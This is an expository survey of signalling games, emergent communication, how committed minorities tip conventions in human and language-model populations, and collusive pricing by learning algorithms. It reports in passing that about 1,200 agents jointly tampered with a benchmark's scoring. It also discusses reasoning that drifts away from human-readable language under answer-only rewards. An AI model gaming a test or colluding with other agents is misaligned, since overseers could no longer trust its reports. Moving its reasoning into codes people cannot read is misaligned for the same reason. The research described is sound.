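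With three or more states, learning can get stuck even when all states are equally likely. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) works through an example of partial pooling, in which one signal covers several states. In the hunt, the stag can now also be to the west, and lookouts also have a green flag. They raise red for both north and south, and sometimes blue and sometimes green for west. Hunters go west on blue or green, but on red some go north and others south, so they are right two thirds of the time.

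Using green only for south would fix the code, but whoever switches first loses. If the lookout switches first, the hunters still go west. A hunter who starts going south on green misses the stag whenever the lookout still uses green for west. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues, about 4.7% of starting points ended in this kind of partial pooling.

These codes are less secure than perfect ones because nothing keeps the lookouts using both blue and green for west. By chance, the lookouts could come to use only blue for west, and the hunters could come to go only north on red. Green is then unused, and nobody finds a stag in the south. If a lookout and a hunter start using green for south, they lose nothing with the others and are always right with each other, so their strategies spread.

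Pawlowitsch worked out the general conditions under which ambiguous codes resist this kind of invasion in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006) and *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (2008). Such a code can't have both an unused signal and a state that receivers never infer. Several states may share a signal only if they use no other signal, and several signals may stand for one state only if they stand for no other state. The code with three flags meets these conditions until the green flag falls out of use by chance.

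Random mutation speeds up the escape from ambiguous codes. Huttegger and colleagues found that with a 1% mutation rate in the two-state game, the set of babbling equilibria shrinks to a single unstable point, while about 99% of the population can use a perfect code. Finite populations with mutation spend most of their time near perfect codes. Persistent noise favours the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt, but it favours the best ones here because a population can drift out of an ambiguous code without lowering its payoff, whereas leaving a perfect code does lower it.

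The learning rule also matters. Simple reinforcement learners repeat a choice more often the more it has been rewarded. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that they fail to reach a perfect code in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight.

### Getting agents to use the channel at all

Neural networks have the same problem. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) points out that a listener that has a single best action without communication should ignore messages that are close to random. The exploration bonus that keeps a speaker's messages varied makes the problem worse.

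In one of their tasks, a speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages. A listener sees the message and a second digit, and both earn a reward of 1 if the listener names the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener is right one time in ten. The other task is a treasure hunt in four tunnels. One agent can see the treasure but can't reach it, and has five symbols to guide the other agent.

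Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training of these independent learners. The signalling term encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations. If H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, the speaker tries to increase

λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²,

where m is the message, x is everything the speaker has experienced in the episode and λ sets the balance. The first part rewards variety overall. The second keeps the message fairly predictable once x is known, with a target of about half the maximum entropy. (Pushing it all the way to zero led to poor solutions.) The listening term rewards the listener for acting differently from how it would act without the messages:

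Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

Here the sum runs over actions a, x′ is the listener's history with the messages removed, and π̄ is a running estimate of its policy without them. Over 50 runs per setting, the share in which useful communication emerged was:

| Added term | Digit sums | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

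An earlier proposal, rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, never worked in the digit task, because the message that most influences a given listener does not depend on which digit the speaker has seen.

Both terms change the agents' incentives while they are on. Most ways of maximising them are useless for the task, but they help by making babbling unstable. Useful codes were apparently already available, since 28% of treasure hunts succeeded without the terms. Eccles and colleagues don't report removing the terms and training further, but the codes in the digit task would probably last. Successful runs with the signalling term earned 0.99 out of 1, so their codes were close to perfect, and neither agent gains by abandoning a perfect code.

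The treasure hunters often settled on something like partial pooling. In a typical run, the agent that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and its partner searched the other three. When the researchers forced the channel to carry the symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached it in 36 steps instead of 101, so it understood the symbol. The added terms had led the agents to communicate, but not to use the best code.

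### Replacing the listener

When agents do communicate, some codes are much easier to learn than others. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) used 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. A speaker describes an object with two symbols from an alphabet of eight, and a listener picks it out from five candidates. There are 64 possible messages, and the agents can earn the full reward with any code that gives each object its own message.

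Li and Bowling first taught new listeners two kinds of ready-made code. Listeners learned much faster when one symbol stood for colour and the other for shape than when the same messages were shuffled among the objects. They then let speakers develop their own codes. In half of the runs, Li and Bowling replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, fifty times in all.

Success was about 97% with or without replacement, but the codes differed. The usual measure of structure is topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. Over 1,000 runs, it rose to an average of 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. New listeners also learned the codes developed with replacement faster.

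A larger, more varied audience weakened the effect. With ten listeners replaced one at a time, similarity stayed at about 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. According to Li and Bowling, replacing a sole listener cuts success to 20%, the level of guessing. Reward is then so low that the exploration bonus dominates, and the speaker's code becomes less fixed and can shift toward one that the new listener learns quickly. When nine experienced listeners remain, success falls only to about 82%, and the speaker keeps its old code. With a smaller exploration bonus, replacement had too little effect to be useful.

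Replacing the listener works like the bursts of exploration in the stag hunt, except that the burst comes from the new listener's ignorance of the code. Replacement selects among existing equilibria, because every unambiguous code earns the same reward with or without new listeners. Li and Bowling didn't continue training after the replacements stopped. The extra structure might well fade at that point, since similarity fell during training with a permanent listener.

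### Does a structured code generalise?

Researchers often value structured codes because they should extend to new cases. An agent that knows the symbols for "red" and "square" should be able to describe the first red square it sees. But topographic similarity doesn't measure this ability. Li and Bowling calculated it over the same 32 objects that the agents trained on, and a listener could have memorised all 32 messages individually. Faster learning by new listeners is a real benefit, but those listeners also learned the same 32 objects.

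Topographic similarity can also miss a regular code. Suppose the colours are numbered 0 to 7 and the shapes 0 to 3. The second symbol gives the shape, and the first gives the colour number plus the shape number, starting again from 0 after 7. A listener that has worked out this rule can read a message about any combination, including ones it has never met. Yet the code scores about 0.56, below the average for the codes that Li and Bowling's replacements produced, because changing only the shape changes both symbols.

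A related objection is that signals may have parts without the receiver understanding those parts separately. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a receiver that learns from all the information available and in effect stores a separate entry for every combination. The paper also describes models that avoid this, including some in which a penalty per signal leads each one to stand for a single feature. The direct test of generalisation is to hold some combinations back from training and see whether the agents can communicate about them.

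### Charging for long messages

Codes can also be inefficient in ways that don't affect the reward. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same is true of codes that neural networks develop. A speaker has to tell a listener which of 1,000 inputs it has received, and the most common input comes up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. In the setting closest to human language, messages can be up to 30 symbols long and use an alphabet of 40 symbols, including one that ends the message.

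The networks did the opposite of what people do. They gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and nearly all messages were close to the limit:

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a length penalty | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

The listener seems to be the reason the messages became long. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would. But an untrained listener's internal responses to the long messages were further apart than its responses to other codes, so long messages were easier to tell apart from the start. Since the speaker wasn't penalized for length, joint training led to long messages.

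Chaabouni and colleagues then added α × (message length) to the loss that the networks minimise. With α at 0.5, frequent inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages. The added term favoured shorter codes among those the listener could decode, whereas previously length had made no difference to the loss.

The penalty also favors silence, which may be why fewer runs succeeded. At this strength, the original long code would incur a length penalty of 14.7 per message. A pair that sent only the end symbol and guessed according to frequency would have a loss of about 5.7. The code the networks reached has a loss of about 3.6, so communicating is better than silence, but networks that start with long messages may stop using the channel before they find a short code. With a large enough α, no runs succeeded.

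Chaabouni and colleagues don't report removing the penalty after training. Without it, a short code that the listener decodes perfectly would still be an equilibrium, but the speaker would no longer have a reason to prefer it. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) looks more broadly for the settings of a plain signalling game that bring its codes closest to human language.

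### Human data before self-play

Agents that have to talk to people need one particular code. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared two ways for agents to learn it. Agents can develop their own code in self-play and then learn the target language from examples, or they can learn from the examples first and then practise together. Some earlier work had assumed that a self-made code would be a good base for learning a human one.

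Learners did better in both tasks when they learned from the examples first. In one task, a speaker uses an artificial language to describe objects with six properties. In the other, it describes a photograph in English so that a listener can pick it out of ten. The researchers tested the listeners with speakers of the target language, on objects and images absent from the training data, so the results measure generalisation.

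A small version of the object task shows why the order of examples and self-play matters. With ten types of object and ten words, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, perfect codes. Examples that fix the meanings of four words leave 6!, or 720. If agents see the examples first, self-play fills in the other six words without contradicting them. If self-play comes first, the agents already have a complete code when they see the examples, and it almost certainly conflicts with them. Suppose their word 7 means "triangle", and the examples teach them that "triangle" is word 2. Correcting word 2 doesn't change word 7, so two words now mean "triangle", and whatever word 2 used to mean may have no word. The trained agents that saw the examples late did end up with incoherent codes of this kind.

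The order selects among codes that were already equilibria, since the reward in self-play is the same either way. It works like a choice of starting point, much as a few observations determined which side of the road agents drove on in Lerer and Peysakhovich's driving game.

Self-play uses no examples, so this is also the only one of the four interventions whose effect researchers tracked after removing it. In the photograph task, most rounds of self-play made the agents worse at English, but when training alternated between examples and self-play, each new round of examples more than made up for the loss. A single phase of examples followed by self-play did much worse than alternating. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly.

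Fifty pairs of agents trained with the same 10,000 captions from different random starts still did slightly better with their own partners than with others, so the captions evidently left a lot undecided. Self-play rewards any description that a partner understands, so it does not tend to restore English where the agents have moved away from it.

### Language models that drift

Language models start with a human language, but training can move them away from it, which researchers call language drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer and are trained with rewards for correct final answers. Supervised training on worked examples keeps the reasoning close to human text, but rewarding only the answer does not constrain the reasoning in this way. In a small Llama model trained with such rewards on school mathematics problems,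 the style of the reasoning changed, and some words came to refer to different things.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer resembles a signalling game in which one network is both sender and receiver. Wording that leads the model to the right answer earns the full reward, whether or not a person can follow it. The model starts out using human language, but once the supervised examples stop, nothing in the reward keeps it doing so.

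Several models trained together could drift toward a code that they share and people can't read, but drift in a single model isn't evidence that a group would settle on the same code. The shaping experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues did train two language models together, but the models chose single-word actions, which left almost no room for drift. With smaller networks trained from scratch, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) shows that a whole population can converge on one code without central control. (In naming games, where a population settles on a word for an object, a few committed speakers can also influence which word wins.)

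Language models can also form new codes without changes to their weights. The vision-language models in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed variants of language for describing images when a prompt explicitly asked them to, some of which may be more efficient than ordinary language. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which languages were passed from one round of a reference game to the next, and easily learned ones did better. This fits Li and Bowling's results with new listeners.

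The design of an agent's memory can matter as much as the prompt. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents play a Lewis game with invented signals. Agents that see only a rolling window of recent rounds do best with a moderate number of possible signals and do worse with more, because the window no longer covers enough of the code. Agents that keep a private notebook across rounds benefit from the extra signals.

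## Committed minorities in human and language-model populations

Experiments on shared names have also included committed agents, which always play the same action. Unlike the shapers described earlier, these agents do not respond to the learners around them. They can influence a group only because the others keep meeting them and learn from those meetings.

The critical mass of an established convention is the smallest committed share of the population that overturns it. In the running stag hunt, suppose everyone hunts hares except a share c committed to stag, and everyone meets everyone equally often. Stag becomes the better reply for the others once c passes the tipping point of 60%. Overturning a stag convention takes a smaller committed share, anything above 40%, because hare becomes the better reply once the chance of meeting a stag hunter falls below 60%.

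A committed group below that size still lowers the tipping point for everyone else. With 30% committed to stag, the share of the whole population choosing stag passes 60% when 43% of the remaining hunters choose it. If half of the uncommitted hunters already choose stag, a committed share of just over 20% tips the rest.

Minorities much smaller than 50% can overturn an established convention, both in models and among people. The reasoning above would rule this out when two conventions have equal payoffs, because it puts the critical mass at 50% in both directions. Small minorities can succeed because learners usually respond to a few recent encounters, which may be unrepresentative, rather than to the whole population.

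### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a version with two names, A and B. Each agent keeps a list holding one name or both, but doesn't count how many others use each name. A speaker says a name from its list, picking at random if it has two. If the listener's list contains that name, both agents keep only that name. If not, the listener adds it.

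Everyone starts with only B, except a share c of agents committed to A. If n_A, n_B and n_AB are the shares of uncommitted agents who hold A, B or both, then in a very large population

dn_B/dt = n_AB² + n_AB × n_B − n_A × n_B − c × n_B.

The two negative terms represent agents who know only B and hear A from a convert or a committed agent. The two positive terms represent the net number of undecided agents who go back to B. An undecided agent drops one of its names the next time it succeeds in a conversation, so two meetings with committed agents in quick succession can convert an agent who has used B for years.

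With c at 5%, the process settles with about 89% of the population still holding only B, 6% holding both names and 1% converted to A. As c rises, this resting point shifts until it disappears at about 9.8%, much as the stag equilibrium disappears under heavy exploration. About 65% of the population still holds only B when c is just below this threshold, but everyone ends up with A when c is just above it.

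Even when the committed minority is below the threshold, a finite population will eventually switch to the minority's convention through chance interactions. Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so it may be extremely long in a large population, whereas above the threshold it grows only logarithmically.

The 10% threshold depends on the details of the rule. If only the listener updates its list, the threshold falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds from 10% to 40% when agents differ in how strongly they are committed.

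### A threshold near 25% among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members of a group met in random pairs, and both typed a name for the person in a photograph. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw what their partner had typed, but not the group's size or what anyone else was doing.

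Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters' confederates then all switched to a different name and used it until the end. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name in the final round. In the five where they made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name when the confederates' share was 25% to 27%, and all of them did when it was 31%.

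The largest committed minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In a group of 24, that is a difference of one person, since five people make up 21% and six make up 25%. In one matched pair of groups, the minority with one more confederate succeeded and the other failed.

*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) accounts for the threshold with a simple model in which each learner uses the name it has seen most often in its last M observations. An M of about 12 fitted the subjects best, and with it the model correctly predicted 80% of their choices.

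If 25% of a large population is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a learner will see the new name in at least seven of twelve observations about 1.4% of the time, and in exactly six about 4% of the time. If learners settle ties at random, around 3.4% of them will use the new name, raising its total share to 27.6%. More learners will then see the new name in most of their observations and switch, and eventually all of them will. With 20% committed, the new name's share stops rising at about 21%.

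In simulations, the exact threshold was 24.2%. Longer memories raise it because larger samples are less likely to be unrepresentative. With a memory of 100, it is about 40%. If learners value the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed share below 10% is enough.

Centola and colleagues use their model to explain why they don't expect 25% to be a universal value. The experiment is still good evidence that a sharp threshold exists, since subjects couldn't tell confederates from anyone else and the researchers assigned subjects to groups at random. It doesn't show whether the new name would have lasted after the confederates left.

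### Predicting when a group will tip

In most groups, nobody plants a committed minority, and the first people to deviate end up worse off. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied how norm change starts under these conditions, using 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, and every group settled on it. People's rewards then changed one by one, at random times, so that green paid them more, until the whole group would have been better off with green. Everyone knew this was happening.

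Partners who chose differently both paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people on the other side. Suppose a share q of the group chooses green, green pays b more than blue, and the penalty rises in proportion to the size of the other side, up to p. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then loses p(1 − q), an expected loss of p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue, the expected loss is pq². Green is therefore better when b is greater than p(1 − 2q), which means that q must exceed

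0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

This is the group's tipping threshold. Some people will move before the group reaches it because they believe their example will bring the change forward. For someone who expects to bring it forward by γ rounds, the personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p. Being willing to go first requires a γ above about 6 when the group's threshold is 43%, but only 1.5 when it is 30%. In the distribution that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to their data, about one person in a hundred meets the higher requirement, and more than half meet the lower one.

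The model predicts that groups will almost always switch if the threshold is below 35% and almost never if it is much above that. The researchers ran six groups in each condition:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Subjects set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
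| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions, and of all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that the share choosing green never passed 20% in the baseline condition. Subjects who could set the penalty raised it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition, and this kept them stuck with blue.

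The poll worked by showing people that the others wanted to move too, without changing anyone's payoffs. Brandts and Cooper's bonus seems to have worked in a similar way. Paying early movers produced more of them in every group, but only half the groups switched, because the payment offered nothing to the more cautious people who had to follow. Most of those who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

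### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each interaction, two agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own score. It didn't mention a wider group or include an instruction to reach a common convention.

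For all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), groups of agents still formed a convention by agreeing on a letter. Groups using any model but the oldest, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

The groups didn't agree on each letter equally often. When the whole alphabet was available, every group settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. More surprisingly, groups also favored one letter when individuals had no measurable preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second, and 56.3% in their third. After that, M tended to become the convention.

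The lean toward M comes from how agents respond to failure. An agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chooses M next 85% of the time. If the rule were unbiased, an agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, would choose Q 85% of the time, but it does so only 45% of the time. A test of agents' first choices can't detect this difference because agents rarely have such memories before they start to interact.

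Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one convention and added agents committed to the other. The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 (16 agents in a group of 24). With Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents.

The Llama 3 groups were larger, had shorter memories and ran under a different time limit, so the range doesn't isolate differences between models. The difference between conventions within one model is better evidence. Agents rarely depart from the stronger convention once it fills their memories, but depart more often from the weaker one. Bergin and Lipman studied state-dependent mistake rates of this kind.

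### How group size changes the winner

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for large populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model the prompt for each possible memory and recorded the probability it assigned to each of two words. Two words and five remembered interactions give only 1,024 full memories, so the whole policy fits in a table. Simulated agents then chose words by looking up their memory in the table, and their behavior closely matched that of agents running on the actual model.

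The researchers did this for four models and eleven word pairs, most of them related to social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same first preference between "her" and "his", but groups built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

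Larger populations are more predictable. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills every agent's memory, but luck averages out as the group grows, and small asymmetries in how agents respond to their memories decide the result. With "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Some combinations became fully predictable with two agents, while others needed about 10,000. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed that preference.

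Someone who decides how many copies of a model to run may therefore also be deciding, probably without knowing it, which convention the copies adopt. But a single agent does carry these biases, despite the phrase "absent in individuals". The tables come from questioning one model at a time, and they reproduce the group's bias. The bias is in how the agent would respond to memories it hasn't yet had, so developers could look for it by testing one agent with many different histories.

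### Different thresholds in each direction

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every ordered pair of eight conventions, using small open models and a memory of three interactions. The conventions were arbitrary labels that all paid the same. These are some of the results for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the names of emotions as labels, numbered I to VIII:

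| Established convention | Committed agents' convention | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| VI | V | 3% |
| V | VI | over 63% |
| V | I | 21% |
| I | V | 29% |
| VIII | II | none needed |
| II | VIII | no size works |

In the stag hunt, the two critical masses of 60% and 40% add up to 100%, because learners respond to the whole population. They add up to about 48% in Centola and colleagues' model and about 20% in the naming game of Xie and colleagues. For the DeepSeek agents, the sum is 50% for the pair of conventions I and V, and at least 66% for the pair V and VI. Roughly, a low sum means that short memories and chance make every convention easier to overturn, while a large gap between the two critical masses means that the agents favor one convention.

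A convention can therefore be hard for one rival to displace and easy for another. A population might then reach another convention by way of a third, with fewer committed agents than a direct change would need. Flint and colleagues found such detours, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention required a smaller total committed share across both stages than the direct route, and the proportion was even lower for longer routes. Such detours were also rarer than they would have been if the same thresholds had been shuffled at random among the pairs of conventions, because the conventions mostly form a consistent ranking.

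The exceptions matter when assessing how secure a convention is. For a few pairs, a detour needed only a minority while a direct change needed a majority, or a detour worked when a direct change was impossible. The thresholds also changed, sometimes rising and sometimes falling, when a third word was available but nobody promoted it. A threshold measured with two options may therefore not hold when agents have more.

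### Hubs and the edges of a network

All of these experiments let anyone meet anyone. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed simulated agents on networks in which each agent meets only its neighbors. They reused the policy tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and measured critical masses in populations of 10,000. One network was very uneven, with most agents having only a few links and a few hubs having dozens. Another was more even. The median critical masses were:

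| Position of committed agents | Uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The order was the same for every model and word pair. Most of the difference seems to come from how often committed agents meet others. On the uneven network, agents have 8.6 links on average, but the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each, or about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents has about the same share, as does the least-connected 35%, with four or five links each. In all three cases, an agent's next partner is committed about one time in six. The same calculation gives roughly 13% for each row of the more even network.

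The results vary widely around these medians. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed on its own, and in 27 it survived until at least 95% of the agents were committed to the alternative.

Sparse networks were often easier to tip than fully mixed populations, even when committed agents were placed at random. For Phi-4, the median critical mass for overturning the weaker convention fell from 26% in a fully mixed population to 10% when every agent had four neighbors. For Llama's stronger convention, it rose from 24% to 31%. Assuming that everyone meets everyone can therefore overstate or understate how secure a convention is.

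The network's structure can also determine which convention wins, even without committed agents. Large mixed populations of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he", but 100,000 agents with four neighbors each always settled on "he". Such reversals are unusual, since the same word won whatever the network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

How committed agents move through a network may matter as much as their position in it. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that copy the majority they have recently seen around them. Committed agents had to make up about 25% of the population when they stayed put, but this critical mass fell roughly tenfold when they occasionally swapped places with a neighbor. Running the simulation longer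 also lowered it, and in most settings the new convention eventually took over from any starting share.

### Agents that remember but do not train

The language-model agents in these studies did not update their weights. They adapted only through a short list of recent interactions in their prompts, so after three or five new interactions an agent had no memory of the old convention, however long the group had followed it. In Centola and colleagues' model, longer memories make conventions harder to overturn, so agents with longer interaction histories might well have higher thresholds. Agents that train on their experience could be even harder to move, or could learn to discount a partner that never adapts.

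The models are also old or small. The newest date from early 2025, and one model in the study of indirect routes has only three billion parameters. Results vary so much between models that the figure for any one pair of words probably won't apply to current systems, though the asymmetry between directions has appeared in every study that tested for it. Every population consisted of copies of a single model, and the large populations ran entirely on extracted tables, which can't capture an agent that reasons about its partners in ways the fixed prompt doesn't allow.

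All the words had the same payoff, so the experiments cleanly test how a group chooses among equally good options, but they leave out the stag hunt's conflict between payoff and safety. Larger groups of deployed agents do coordinate on consequential actions. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and jointly tampered with a benchmark's scoring. No study has yet measured a critical mass in a population like this.

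## Steering nobody intended: pricing algorithms

A firm that hands its pricing to a learning program usually just wants a good profit, unlike experimenters who plant a committed minority and know which convention they want. Whoever sets up the program chooses the learning rule, the allowed prices or the wording of a prompt for ordinary technical reasons, but those choices can decide whether the firms in a market compete or charge nearly as much as a monopolist would.

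### A market with many equilibria

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market that much of the later research has reused. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round both set a price at the same time, and the cheaper firm attracts more of the customers, but not all of them. For every 100 potential customers, the profits work out like this:

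| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The first row is the equilibrium if the firms meet only once. The second row is what a monopolist owning both firms would choose, but at those prices either firm could gain 7.4 by cutting its price to 1.66.

As in the earlier Cournot example, the threat of punishment can make cheating unprofitable when the game repeats. If both firms would respond to a price cut by charging 1.47 forever, a firm that cuts its price gains 7.4 in profit now and loses about 11.5 in every later round. Cutting is unprofitable if the firms value next round's profit at more than about 39% of this round's. Calvano and colleagues set that weight at 95%, so any common price from 1.47 to 1.92 can be an equilibrium.

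### High prices from trial and error

Each firm in the simulation is an independent Q-learning program that takes both firms' prices from the previous round as input. With 15 allowed prices, each program has 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. In the main experiment, 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. A session ends when neither program's highest-rated price in any situation has changed for 100,000 rounds.

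Calvano and colleagues measure the result as a profit gain, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through prices.

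Other settings mattered much more. When the researchers lowered the weight on the next round's profit from 95% to 35%, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the allowed prices could account for most of what remained. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned only modest gains. A program can't punish price cuts it has no memory of, and the threat of punishment does little to deter a program that gives future profit little weight. These results therefore suggest that punishment had been keeping prices high.

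### One forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for punishment. They waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned policies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, more or less regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices were usually back at their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

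This controlled perturbation shows that high prices survive a brief disturbance as long as both firms keep their policies, but not whether they would survive a change in the policies themselves. In an experiment more informative on that question, Calvano and colleagues paired settled programs from different sessions and let them keep learning without random exploration. The profit gain fell at once from 85% to about 20%. Each original pair had evidently developed its own convention, much as separately trained drivers had settled on different sides of the road. The profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the original training time. So learning itself tends to lead these programs back to high prices, even after a change of partner has badly disrupted them.

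### Learning about prices the firm didn't charge

High prices can also appear when punishment is impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two firms with identical products that cost 2 to make. All customers buy from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10, and the firms split the market if they tie. The pricing programs have no memory of past prices and maximise only the current round's profit. With 100 allowed prices, the competitive outcome is for both firms to charge 2.03 or both to charge 2.13.

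The researchers varied which estimates a program updates after each round. They ran 100 simulations per rule, differing only in the starting estimates:

| Estimates updated after each round | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, using the profit it would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| The price charged, and any estimate that conflicts with the rule that higher prices don't sell more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

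Two firms that both charge 8.34 earn 3.17 each. Either could cut its price by 0.1, take the whole market and earn 6.24, but neither does, because earlier training left its estimate of the profit at 8.24 too low. The estimates for all prices start between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so a program keeps trying new prices as each one earns less than estimated. Whenever it tries 8.24 while its rival is cheaper, it sells nothing, and the estimate for 8.24 falls by a tenth. Fifteen such rounds take an estimate from 15 down to 3.1. Once both firms have settled on 8.34, which reliably earns 3.17, neither tries 8.24 again, so the estimate is never corrected.

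Under the second rule, the estimate for 8.24 would rise toward 6.24 without the firm charging that price, and the firm would soon undercut its rival. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) prove in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* that short-sighted programs like these can settle only at a Nash equilibrium if they correctly update their estimates for every price, but can settle at any allowed price if they update only the estimate for the price they charged. The update rule in this market therefore mainly determines whether the learners reach an equilibrium, rather than which one they reach.

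With the narrow update rule, prices ended above the competitive level less often as the number of firms grew, falling from 100% of simulations with two firms to 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. Adding a period of random exploration lowered prices only a little. The third rule in the table lowered them far more, and it needs only the firm's own sales and some elementary economics.

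When the programs did take past prices and future profits into account, updating every price still led to prices above the competitive level, though well below those from the narrow rule. So the way programs learn causes part of the price increase in such markets, and threats may cause another part.

### Punishment or failed learning

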